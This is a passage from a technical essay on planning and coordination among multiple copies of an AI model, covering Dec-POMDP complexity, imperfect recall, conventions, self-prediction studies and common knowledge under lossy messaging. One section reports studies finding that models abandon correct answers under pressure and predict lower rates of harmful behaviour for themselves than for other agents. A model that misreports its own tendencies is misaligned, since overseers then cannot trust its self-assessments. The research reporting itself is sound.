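In some teams, the result depends only on how many members take each action. A planner can then treat joint policies as the same if they differ only in who does what. *Lifting DecPOMDPs for Nanoscale Systems* (Braun, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea to Dec-POMDPs. It was meant for medical devices made of DNA, which might work in groups of hundreds of thousands but come in only a few types. Later work described the team by how many members took each action and made each observation. This shrank the model but enlarged the set of policies, because each policy then had to respond to every possible tally of observations.

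Karabulut and Braun avoid this by counting policies instead. If twelve agents each have two actions, two observations and two steps, each agent has 8 policies, and together they have 8^12, or about 69 billion, joint policies. If it doesn't matter which agent follows which policy, the planner only has to decide how many agents follow each one. Karabulut and Braun call each such tally a histogram. There are 19!/(12! × 7!), or 50,388, histograms, which is the number of ways to arrange twelve interchangeable agents and seven dividers in a row.

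The paper proves that, for a fixed horizon and fixed numbers of actions, observations, and agent types, three quantities grow only polynomially with the number of agents: the number of histograms, the computation needed to evaluate one, and the running time of its dynamic-programming method.

The fixed horizon is essential because the number of policies open to each agent, *p*, grows rapidly with the horizon. Their bound on the number of histograms for a team of one type is *N*^*p*, where *N* is the number of agents. For two steps, *p* is 8. For four steps, it is 32,768, and the twelve agents have about 3 × 10^45 histograms. Counting merges only joint policies that differ solely in which agent follows which policy, so it can shorten the list by at most a factor of *N*!, however long the horizon. That factor is about 479 million for twelve agents but only 2 for two agents, and the tiling proof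 needs only two.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee an easy problem either. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) uses a 1985 result by John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans to show that planning for two agents that share no information is NP-hard even for a single step. This doesn't conflict with Karabulut and Braun, who hold the number of observations fixed.

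Their method also needs the environment to be symmetric in two ways:

1. All agents of one type have the same possible actions and observations.
2. If two agents of one type exchange actions, the transition probabilities and the reward stay the same. If they exchange observations, the probability of the observations in a given state stays the same.

Shared weights provide neither. In the shop, all three instances could be perfect copies, but it would still matter whether the one with database access or the one with payment queue access does the restarting. A hundred copies with the same tools and permissions, each taking the next ticket from one queue, would come much closer to having both.

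The tiling problem breaks the second condition. Its state records, for example, that the first agent's digit was 0 and the second's was 1, so the exchanged observations have probability zero in that state. Wang and Lawry (2026) use a looser kind of symmetry in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*. Two agents are of the same type if exchanging them, and relabeling the states, actions and observations to match, does not change the value of any policy. They show that agents with a common reward can still be of different types.

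The unlabelled tiling problem is not symmetric in Wang and Lawry's sense, because it checks the corner only for the first agent and neighbours only in one order. Adding the mirror image of each check makes the process treat both agents alike, and the proof still holds. Planning therefore remains NEXP-hard even when the copies are identical and the environment is symmetric.

Very large teams can lose less from having no labels. If 10,000 copies should split evenly between two jobs and each tosses a coin to choose, the split is typically off by about 50 copies, or 0.5% of the team. Ten copies tossing coins split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time*, prove that for teams of interchangeable agents, one randomized policy shared by all becomes optimal as the number of agents goes to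 infinity. In that limit, the agents can use information about the state of the whole population. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) extends this work to teams with several kinds of agent. These results apply when only proportions matter, so they don't help ten copies that must each take a different task.

Even a population this large can fail if its members settle on different optimal policies, as the two instances restarting the login service might. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (2024) gives an example of this failure in a large population. Copies that are certain to follow one common policy can't fail this way.

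### One player who forgets which copy it is

A group of unlabelled copies can also be seen as a single player who acts several times and never knows which turn it is. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, meaning that the player at some point lacks information it had earlier. One reason to study such players, according to Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, is that people may run many instances of one AI agent in different places, none of which has the others' information.

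The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver on a road with two exits can't tell them apart or remember having passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Two unlabelled copies of a model would be in the same position if each in turn had to either finish a job or hand it on, and the best result required the first to hand it on and the second to finish it.

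Always leaving is worth 0, and always continuing is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of leaving at the second is *p*(1 − *p*) and the chance of passing both is *p*². The expected value is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The expected payoff is highest when 4 − 6*p* = 0, which gives *p* = 2/3 and a payoff of 4/3. Signs labelling the exits "exit 1" and "exit 2" would raise it to 4. Tewolde and colleagues point out that randomizing helps the driver but would never help a lone agent with perfect recall.

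The driver also has no reason to abandon the plan on reaching an exit. With *p* = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so 3/5 of all visits to an exit are visits to the first. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first exit leads to the second, where following the plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, while continuing from the second is worth 1. Continuing now is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well. (These averages are above 4/3 because they count the visits to each exit, and runs that reach the second exit count twice.)

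This calculation assumes that a driver who changes their decision at one exit still behaves the same way at the other. It is the single-player version of the result by Emmons and colleagues that when all copies use the best common strategy, none can gain by changing alone.

The driver's value is a simple polynomial in *p*, but larger games give polynomials in many variables, which can be very hard to maximize. Suppose two copies each name a person from a list, and score 1 if they name two different people who know each other. A planner who can give the copies different instructions can assign them any two acquaintances on the list and score 1 every time. Unlabelled copies must both use the same probabilities. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that such copies do best by choosing evenly from the largest group of people who all know one another, which gives an average score of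 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the group. Finding *k* is NP-hard, so removing the labels makes a trivial planning problem hard.

Even a plan that neither copy could improve alone isn't always easy to find. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, Ghosh and Hollender (2024) study two players who have the same payoff and must use the same strategy. They prove that finding an equilibrium is complete for CLS, a class of problems that local search methods such as gradient descent can solve, though perhaps not in polynomial time. This result concerns extremely precise solutions. Gradient descent can find an equilibrium with a modest error in polynomial time.

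For games that unfold over several moves, the known results on imperfect recall are:

- **The best strategy.** Deciding whether a single player with imperfect recall can reach a given expected value is NP-hard. With perfect recall it takes only polynomial time.
- **Close approximations.** Unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve without error in polynomial expected time, no algorithm can get within any chosen error of the best value in time polynomial in the size of the game and the inverse of the error. Tewolde and colleagues prove this even for games in which all the player's decisions look alike.
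- **The exact class.** Gimbert and colleagues showed in 2020 that the exact decision problem is complete for ∃ℝ, which covers questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. This class lies between NP and PSPACE.
- **Equilibria.** Finding a strategy that passes the driver's test at every decision is CLS-hard, and CLS-complete for many well-known games, including the absent-minded driver.

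These classes look milder than NEXP because Tewolde and colleagues measure time against the size of the whole game tree, which lists every possible course of events. A Dec-POMDP describes the same problem much more briefly. The tree for the trillion-cell tiling problem would have more than 10^24 branches, one for each pair of cells, so even an algorithm that was fast relative to the tree's size would be too slow to use.

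A role label removes only part of the forgetting. The driver can't tell two decisions in the same run apart, which Tewolde and colleagues call "absentmindedness". A label prevents this by identifying which copy is deciding. But the second copy still lacks the first copy's observations, so a single player standing in for all the labelled copies still has imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy remains NP-hard without absentmindedness, even in games at most four moves deep with two actions at each decision.

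## What instances gain from knowing one another's policy

An instance that knows its partners' policies knows what each partner would do after any history. The standard model of team planning, the Dec-POMDP, already allows for this knowledge, because the planner chooses all the local policies together and can give every agent the full list without changing the problem. Knowing the joint policy therefore can't reduce the difficulty that Bernstein and colleagues proved. It does spare a team the separate problem of working with partners whose policies are unknown.

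### An assumption the model already makes

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) assumes that the task description is common knowledge. An agent can then work out the joint policy for itself by running the same planning algorithm as the others, with the same rule for breaking ties, but it has to do the whole hard computation.

In the tiling problem, for example, each agent may have a copy of the finished tiling, so it knows what the other would answer for any cell. But it doesn't know which cell the other has seen, and someone must still find the tiling before the agents can use it.

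Knowing a partner's policy makes one task easier, namely finding the best reply to that policy. Once the policy is fixed, the partner's behaviour becomes part of the environment, so the task is a single-agent problem. If the partner's policy is a fast program, a planner can find the best reply with a polynomial amount of memory by exploring one branch at a time and summing over the partner's possible histories.

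However, a team can miss the best joint policy even when each member makes the best reply to the others. In the example of the two rescuers with a penalty of 20 for splitting up, if both follow their signals, each is making the best reply to the other, and the team averages −0.4. They could average 0 by always entering the left door, but even though both know the joint policy perfectly, neither can get there by changing alone.

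### Reading actions and silences

While the team is working, an agent that knows a partner's policy can use the partner's actions to infer what the partner has seen. Suppose the shop's database is equally likely to be healthy or corrupted, and only the database instance can tell which. The database instance can pause writes, which loses the team 1 point and has no other effect here. The payment instance sees whether writes are paused, then releases the waiting payments or holds them. Releasing them earns 10 points if the database is healthy and loses 10 if it is corrupted. Holding them earns nothing.

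If the payment instance knows that its partner pauses writes exactly when the database is corrupted, it holds the payments after a pause and releases them otherwise. The team averages ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5 points.

Now suppose the partner is a stranger. Half of all possible partners pause writes to protect a corrupted database, and the other half pause them to take a clean backup of a healthy one. After a pause, Bayes' rule gives the probability of corruption as

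(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½,

which is what it was before. Releasing and holding are now equally good, and the team averages −0.5 because it still pays for the pauses. The stranger's action depends on the state of the database just as closely as the known partner's did, but the payment instance can't decode it.

Silence works the same way. Let the chance of corruption be 20%, and let the database instance send a warning only if it finds any. One message in ten gets lost. If no warning arrives, the probability of corruption falls to

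(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

A payment instance that assigns a 50% chance to its partner sending warnings at all can lower the figure only to about 12%. With a reliable channel and a shared clock, a team can get more information from silence. If the partner may send one message in any of seven agreed minutes, or none, its choice distinguishes eight cases.

A Dec-POMDP planner has to take all of this into account, because an action's value depends partly on what the partners will infer from it. Signalling through actions improves the best plan but also makes that plan harder to find.

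### Conventions and strangers

Neither meaning of the pause is better, so the team only needs to share one. Agents that learn together pick up such conventions without anyone designing them, because training adapts each agent to the others. Their policies can fit together without the agents representing the convention or reasoning about it. Agents from a separate training run may have settled on a different convention. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for the problem of working with a partner that an agent has never trained with.

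Agents that don't know one another's policy can lose most of their reward, as a game with ten levers shows. Two agents get a reward only if they pull the same lever, and they can't communicate. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents from the same training run settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, agents from different runs match one time in nine and average about 0.11.

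In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called Other-Play, which, as Wang and Lawry describe it, uses the symmetries of the environment to reduce dependence on arbitrary conventions. Ordinary training looks for policies π¹ and π² that maximize the expected reward *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximizes the average of

*J*(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the problem unchanged, such as a shuffle of the nine equal levers. Under this shuffling, no lever that pays 1 can produce a match more than one time in nine. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one of its kind and always stays where it is, so the agents learn to pull that one. Agents from separate runs then earn 0.9 together.

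Instances of one trained model can do better than that and earn the full 1 by relying on an ordinary convention, but only if they have already learned it. The three instances in the shop have probably never trained together on a repair like this one, so they would have to work out during the job what a copy of themselves is likely to do.

### Can an instance predict its own copy?

An instance with the same weights as its partner could in principle compute the partner's output by running the partner's input, but it doesn't have that input. It could run the model on every history the partner may have had, but with two possible observations per step, there are up to 1,023 of them after ten steps. The output is also random, so if the partner restarts a service 60% of the time in some situation, nobody can predict that decision correctly more than 60% of the time. Giving the instances a shared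 random seed would remove this randomness only where their contexts are the same.

Each simulation also requires a full run of the model, and the number of runs multiplies if the simulated partner runs simulations too. If three instances each simulate the other two, reasoning *d* levels deep takes 2^(*d*+1) − 1 runs, or 15 for three levels.

Instances would need much less computation if a model could predict what it would do without doing it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten models on this and allowed no written reasoning before the answer. When asked for a specific word among the first ten of a reply they had not yet written, the models were right 38% to 60% of the time. Another task was closer to inferring a partner's observation from its action. The model was shown one of its own answers and had to pick which of five versions of a question had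 produced it. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 61%, compared with 20% for guessing.

In a third task, a model wrote ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy guessed the word more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence of an advantage particular to copies, since the clues were in plain English and nearly every model did equally well. Stronger evidence is that, on average across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Naphade and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 could forecast which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after long reasoning, and these forecasts matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did.

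Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got a much less encouraging result with twelve entries from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured how often each model did things such as give up a correct answer under pressure, and then asked it to predict those rates across different situations. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

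| What the predictions came from | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
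| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI systems in general. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying their own tendencies. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, self-prediction improved for that behaviour, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the tuned model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

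Naphade and colleagues mostly asked about a model's response to a prompt in front of it, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations, including some long tasks with tools. An instance that has to guess what its partner did with a log the instance hasn't seen is closer to what Blandfort and Pawar studied. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the overall evidence is mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own inner states.

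Much of this dispute is about where the predictions come from. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) counts a report as introspective only if it predicts the model's own probabilities better than a nearly identical model could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work arguing that a model predicts itself well only because it predicts similar models well, and no model is more similar to it than itself. The distinction hardly matters for a team of copies, because they are as similar as partners can be and predictions from either source would help. The accuracy of the predictions does matter, and correlations around 0.24 are too weak to support a plan in which one instance acts on its prediction of what another has done.

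### Matching without messages

Copies may coordinate without predicting anything, if they are simply inclined to give the same answer. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a positive number and so on, for twelve topics in all. Some were asked only for a valid answer. Others would earn a reward if they matched an unseen partner, or if they differed from one. The table gives the share of pairs that agreed:

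| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Most of the copies' success at matching comes from habit, since they already give the same answer 58% of the time when they don't need to match. The rest comes from changing strategy when they do. When asked for a positive number, the models chose 1 in only 5.8% of their answers if any number would do, but in 78.8% if the answers had to match.

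The same habit hurts copies that need to differ. This isn't because they lack alternatives. When Ballestero and colleagues had the models write out up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature made copies agree less often on every task and lowering it made them agree more often, so no setting was best for both matching and differing. (The change was statistically significant only for lower temperatures.)

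One variation of the experiment tested policy knowledge directly by telling the models that their partner was an identical copy. In the main experiment, they knew only that it was another language model. The models discussed the new information at length in their reasoning, but agreement rose by only 1.7 percentage points when they had to match and fell by 2 when they had to differ. Neither change was significant. Models without built-in reasoning got noticeably better at differing. In this test, the advantage of copies came from being alike, and knowing that they were alike added almost nothing. The data are from November 2025, so the models are now a year old.

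In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. The models then played single-round games without messages, each trying to maximize its own reward. A score of 1 means the best joint result, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst joint result. Of the two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven types of two-player game and GPT-5.6 Luna in four, but several of the smaller open models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions.

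Larger groups did worse. In games between two teams of two or three agents, most of the open models fell below 0 in most types of game once each agent had a choice of three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues left the hosted models out of the team games because of the cost, so this result may not apply to stronger models. The experiment also had no condition in which the models believed they were facing strangers, so it can't show how much the information about the partner contributed.

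More thinking doesn't necessarily help either. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Higher reasoning settings didn't improve their results. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first option, although the options came in random order. Two copies following this rule will choose differently if their lists start with different options. They fail despite having the same policy, because it depends on a detail of the context that they don't share.

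A developer can avoid most of these failures by writing the convention into every instance's instructions, in a line such as "A pause means the database is corrupted."

### The policy is fixed in advance, but events are not

Instructions can make a policy common knowledge before the work starts, but they can't do this for something that happens later. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) draws on an earlier distinction between two ways a group can gain common knowledge. One is membership of a community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means. In a computer system, this corresponds to information that designers put into every machine beforehand. The other is being present together when something happens, which is hard to reproduce in machines that only exchange messages.

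The muddy children puzzle involves both. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then reasons that the other would have said yes if they had seen a clean forehead, so both say yes the second time.

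The children can interpret that first "no" because each knows how the other reasons, which is policy knowledge. But they also need the announcement, even though both could already see what it tells them. Without it, neither child can be sure that the other sees any mud, so neither learns anything from a "no" and both would keep saying it forever. It wouldn't help if the father told each child the same thing in private.

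### Why another acknowledgement is never enough

Jim Gray's coordinated attack problem, from 1978, shows the difficulty of coordinating through messages that may not arrive. Two generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A doesn't know whether that message arrived, and the same problem recurs with each further message.

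Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. If no messages are delivered, general B has never heard of the plan. Suppose that *k* messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The generals never attack separately, so the receiver must attack even if the last message doesn't arrive. Then *k* messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

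The proof covers every rule the generals could follow, even if both know the rule completely. Knowing each other's policy doesn't help because they still can't be sure whether the last message arrived. Each delivered message adds a level of "A knows that B knows", but a guaranteed joint attack requires infinitely many levels. Halpern and Moses show that, strictly speaking, practical distributed systems can't attain common knowledge through communication, because they can't guarantee that two machines will act at exactly the same moment.

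*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) adds probabilities and payoffs. Both players should choose A in the usual situation and B in a rarer one, which only player 1 can recognize. When the rare situation arises, player 1's computer sends a message, and the two computers then automatically confirm every message and every confirmation until one gets lost. Each has a small probability ε of getting lost. Each player gets *M* if both choose the right action. A player who chooses B alone loses *L*, which is more than *M*, while a player who chooses A never loses anything.

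One might expect the players to choose B after, say, fifty confirmations. They don't, if player 1 sensibly chooses A in the usual situation. A player 2 who has received nothing probably faces the usual situation and so also chooses A. Now consider a player 1 who has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either the message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it was the message is therefore

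ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is just over one half. In that case player 2 has received nothing and will choose A. Choosing B is then a losing bet, so player 1 chooses A. A player 2 whose first reply went unanswered can reason in the same way about player 1, and the argument climbs through every number of confirmations. According to *Faulty Communication*, a later study of the game, the result survives more realistic timing of messages and more than two players.

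### When a small risk of disagreement is acceptable

Instances on one team are better placed to coordinate than Rubinstein's players. His argument relies on each player avoiding a loss that falls only on whoever chooses B alone. Suppose the whole team loses 20 points if its members choose differently, earns 10 if both choose the right action, and earns nothing if both choose A when B is right. A planner can give both instances the rule "choose B if you have sent or received a warning". If 1% of messages get lost, the team averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 points in the rare situation where B is right, compared with nothing if both always choose A.

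The rule also holds when the sender gets no confirmation. Keeping to B then has an expected value of about −5.1 points, compared with about −9.9 for switching to A, because the partner may well have received the warning. Knowing the policy helps a great deal here, because the sender can count on a partner that received the warning to choose B. Sending the warning five times, with independent losses, would cut the chance that none arrives to one in ten billion. Few repairs need more certainty than that, even though it falls short of common knowledge.

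Losses aren't always independent, because a broken link can lose all five copies. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study the worst case, in which an adversary decides which messages arrive. A fixed rule such as "attack after ten messages" fails, because the adversary can stop the messages when one general has reached the threshold and the other hasn't. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch had already found a way around this, in which one general secretly draws a random number from 1 to *R*, the number of message rounds, and includes it in their messages. Each general counts the levels of "I know that you know" they have reached, and attacks if that count is at least the secret number.

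The two counts never differ by more than one, so only one value of the secret number can make the generals disagree. An adversary who can't read the messages hits that value with probability 1/*R*. With a hundred rounds, the risk of disagreement is therefore at most 1%, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a lower risk in that many rounds.

A coordinator that sends the same warning to everyone can help too. *Coordination in an Email Game Without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players alike, and finds that they can settle on the riskier but better action if messages fail rarely enough. An instance that receives the warning knows there is a probability of 1 − ε that its partner received it too. Even with Rubinstein's payoffs, choosing B is worthwhile if (1 − ε)*M* exceeds ε*L*. For *M* = 10 and *L* = 20, this holds for any failure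 rate below one third.

Many jobs don't need simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that are attainable in practice, for actions that only have to happen eventually or within a set time of one another. In the shop, the database instance only has to restore the backup before the payment instance releases the payments, so the payment instance can wait for a message that the restoration is complete. If that message gets lost, customers wait longer, but the shop doesn't charge anyone twice.

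Pynadath and Tambe avoid the difficulty by assuming that messages arrive instantly and without error, and that every agent knows this and knows that the others do. Whatever an agent sends therefore becomes common knowledge at once.

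## When communication turns many instances into one planner

Of the three proposed ways around the hardness, only fast messages can move team planning into an easier complexity class. If every instance can share its latest observation with all the others instantly and without penalty, the team faces the same planning problem as a single agent. The result requires all of these conditions, and even a tiny penalty per message restores the worst-case hardness.

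### Sharing every observation

Pynadath and Tambe add messages to the Dec-POMDP by splitting each step in two. Every agent first receives an observation and sends a message, then reads the others' messages and acts. Messages don't change the state, but sending them may reduce the team's reward. Communication is free if messages never reduce the reward and each one can hold a whole observation.

They prove that when communication is free, no message policy beats reporting every observation as it arrives. Under another policy, the agents might stay silent, summarize or even lie. Agents that report everything have the full record, so they can work out which messages they would have sent under any such policy and which actions they would then have chosen. They can take those actions and earn the same reward.

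With full reporting, all the agents have the same history, which lists everyone's observations at every step. A joint policy then only has to give one joint action for each such history. Pynadath and Tambe turn this into a POMDP by keeping the states, transition probabilities and rewards, and treating each list of observations as one observation and each list of actions as one action. Any policy for this POMDP also works for the team, because every agent can look up the shared history and carry out its own part of the joint action. (Copies of a model still need role labels, or they won't know which part is theirs.)

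The team's problem is therefore no harder than a POMDP, which puts it in PSPACE. It is also no easier, because every POMDP is a team problem with one agent. If the pooled observations always reveal the state, the same argument works with an MDP in place of the POMDP, and the problem is P-complete. The table gives the results for two or more agents, again with a short horizon:

| What the agents see | No messages | Free messages |
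|---|---|---|
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate signs that may be imperfect even together | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The full state, but only between them | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| The full state, each on its own | P-complete | P-complete |

Messages make no difference in the first and last rows because no agent has anything to tell the others. In the two middle rows, they remove the difficulty that private observations cause. For example, the two rescuers would tell each other their signals and average 6 points instead of 0.

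Pooling observations doesn't reveal facts that no instance can observe. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), exact planning for one agent is PSPACE-hard even if each state determines the observation it produces, since several states may produce the same observation. If a failing disk and a failing network card produce the same entries in all three logs, a single planner with all three still has a hard problem.

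### A thousand instances have too many joint actions

"P-complete" means that the planning time is polynomial in the length of the input, and the input lists every joint action. If each of *n* instances has two actions, there are 2^*n* joint actions, and the table of transition probabilities needs entries for each one. Ten instances have 1,024 joint actions, thirty have more than a billion, and a thousand have 2^1,000, or about 10^301. Nobody could write down a table that large, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the table's size is useless for a thousand instances.

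Real problems often have a much shorter description, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm for problems described that way. Suppose each of 1,000 instances sets one switch on or off, and the team earns 1 point if the settings satisfy every condition in a given list. The job takes a single step, but finding the best joint action can still mean solving 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Unlimited communication doesn't help, because every instance already has all the information.

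Some large teams avoid this explosion. If the reward is a sum of separate parts and no instance affects another's part, the planner can make 1,000 separate choices. If it matters only how many instances take each action, as in the problems that Karabulut and Braun study, a thousand instances with two actions each give the planner just 1,001 cases to compare, one for each number of instances that could take the first action. A team of a thousand therefore needs structure of this kind as well as communication. The shop's three instances can manage without it because, with three actions each, they have only 27 joint actions.

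### When messages cost something

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding direct communication does not change the worst-case complexity of the problems they study. This is consistent with the free-communication theorems because the two results cover different sets of problems. Goldman and Zilberstein include problems where the penalty for sending a message is so high that the best team never sends any, and those problems are as hard as if there were no channel. The free-communication theorems exclude such problems because they set the penalty to zero. Goldman and Zilberstein agree with Pynadath and Tambe that the problem is P-complete when communication is free, constant and reveals the full state. Pynadath and Tambe also prove that it is NEXP-complete if messages can carry any penalty.

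Penalizing messages in the reward doesn't make planning harder than NEXP either. Sending a message is an action and receiving one is an observation, so a planner can treat the problem as an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein do this for agents that jointly see the full state, adding one bit to the state to record whether the agents are talking or acting.

Even a tiny penalty for sending messages keeps the problem hard. In the tiling problem, the agents must achieve an expected reward of zero, the highest possible, so they must stay silent if each message reduces the reward by even a millionth of a point. The proof by Bernstein and colleagues then applies unchanged. Without a penalty, the agents could tell each other their cells, and the problem would be easy.

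However, very little reward is at stake in this example. For the trillion-cell board, each agent can send its 40 digits to the other, which reduces their reward by 0.00008 points in total. The agents then pass every check, as long as the lists permit a suitable pair of tiles for each case. The hard part is determining whether they could have avoided this small loss by finding a consistent tiling.

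The same reasoning gives a bound for any team. Suppose reporting everything would deduct at most *C* points from the team's score over the whole job. Deductions can't raise the best achievable score, and the team can follow the plan that would be best without them and accept the loss. Its score is therefore at most *C* points below the best possible. If three instances each send ten messages, with 0.01 points deducted per message, they lose at most 0.3 points by planning as if there were no deductions. They still have to solve the pooled problem, which is PSPACE-hard unless their logs together reveal the state.

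If reporting everything would reduce the team's reward too much, the agents also have to decide when to communicate and what to send. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that when every message reduces the reward by the same amount and the agents jointly see the full state, sending the latest observation is as good as sending any other message. If longer messages reduce the reward more, a summary may be better. For example, two robots trying to meet might send one coordinate instead of two, or only their distance from a landmark.

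### Late messages and an imagined coordinator

When messages arrive late, what an agent knows has two parts. Common information is what every agent has received, and private information is what only that agent has observed. If every instance in the shop posts its latest log entries and the others read them one step later, the common information includes everything up to the previous step, and each instance's private information is its newest entry.

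Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis introduced a way to plan for such teams in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. The coordinator gives each agent a rule, called a prescription, that assigns an action to each piece of private information the agent might have. The agent then applies the rule to what it has actually seen. The coordinator can't choose the actions directly because the best action may depend on an agent's private information.

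In the rescuers' problem, a prescription is one of the four rules a rescuer could use, such as "follow the signal", so the coordinator chooses among sixteen pairs of rules. Suppose both rescuers first hear a broadcast that the victim is behind the left door, and such broadcasts are right 80% of the time. With the penalty of 20 for splitting up, the best pair is now for both to go left, which averages 6 points. The rescuers' private signals are still too risky to use, but they can safely act on the broadcast because each knows the other has heard it.

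This turns the team's problem into a POMDP with one decision-maker, the coordinator. Its hidden state consists of the original state and every agent's private information, its actions are lists of prescriptions, and its observations are the information that becomes common to all agents at each step. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) describes the coordinator's belief as a probability distribution over the state and all the agents' local memories. Every agent has the common information, so each can work out the same prescriptions and apply its own without an actual coordinator while the team is working.

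The method works for any amount of sharing, from none to full. If the agents share everything, a prescription is just an action, and the coordinator's problem is the pooled POMDP. If they share nothing, each prescription has to specify an action for every possible private history, and the coordinator's problem is as hard as the original one. According to the survey *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), the method also covers delayed and periodic sharing.

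The coordinator's problem gets harder quickly as the delay grows. With two actions, two possible observations and a delay of *d* steps, an agent has 2^*d* possible private histories and therefore 2^(2^*d*) prescriptions. A delay of one step gives 4 prescriptions for each agent, three steps give 256, and five steps give more than four billion. If the delay is as long as the job, no information becomes common in time to be useful, and the problem is NEXP-hard again.

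Delay also affects how the coordinator interprets past actions. The other agents can learn something from a pause in database writes only if they know the rule behind it, so the coordinator's belief generally depends on the earlier prescriptions. But if the log entry that prompted the pause is shared with all the agents one step later, they no longer need the rule, and the coordinator's belief doesn't depend on the strategy they have been following. This makes it much easier to plan backwards from the last step, because planners don't have to try every earlier strategy.

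### Lost messages and broken links

A lost message does less damage if everyone knows it was lost. Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem*, study two agents that each see their own part of the state and decide at every step whether to ask for an exchange, which carries a penalty. If either one asks, both parts become common knowledge unless the exchange fails, which happens with a fixed probability. Both agents know who asked and whether the exchange worked.

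Failures are therefore part of the common information, and the coordinator method still applies. Because neither agent can influence the other's part of the state, Sudhakara and colleagues can also show that an agent loses nothing by forgetting its own past and using only its present local state and the common information. They then compute the best strategy with a coordinator that first gives each agent a rule for when to ask, and then a rule for how to act.

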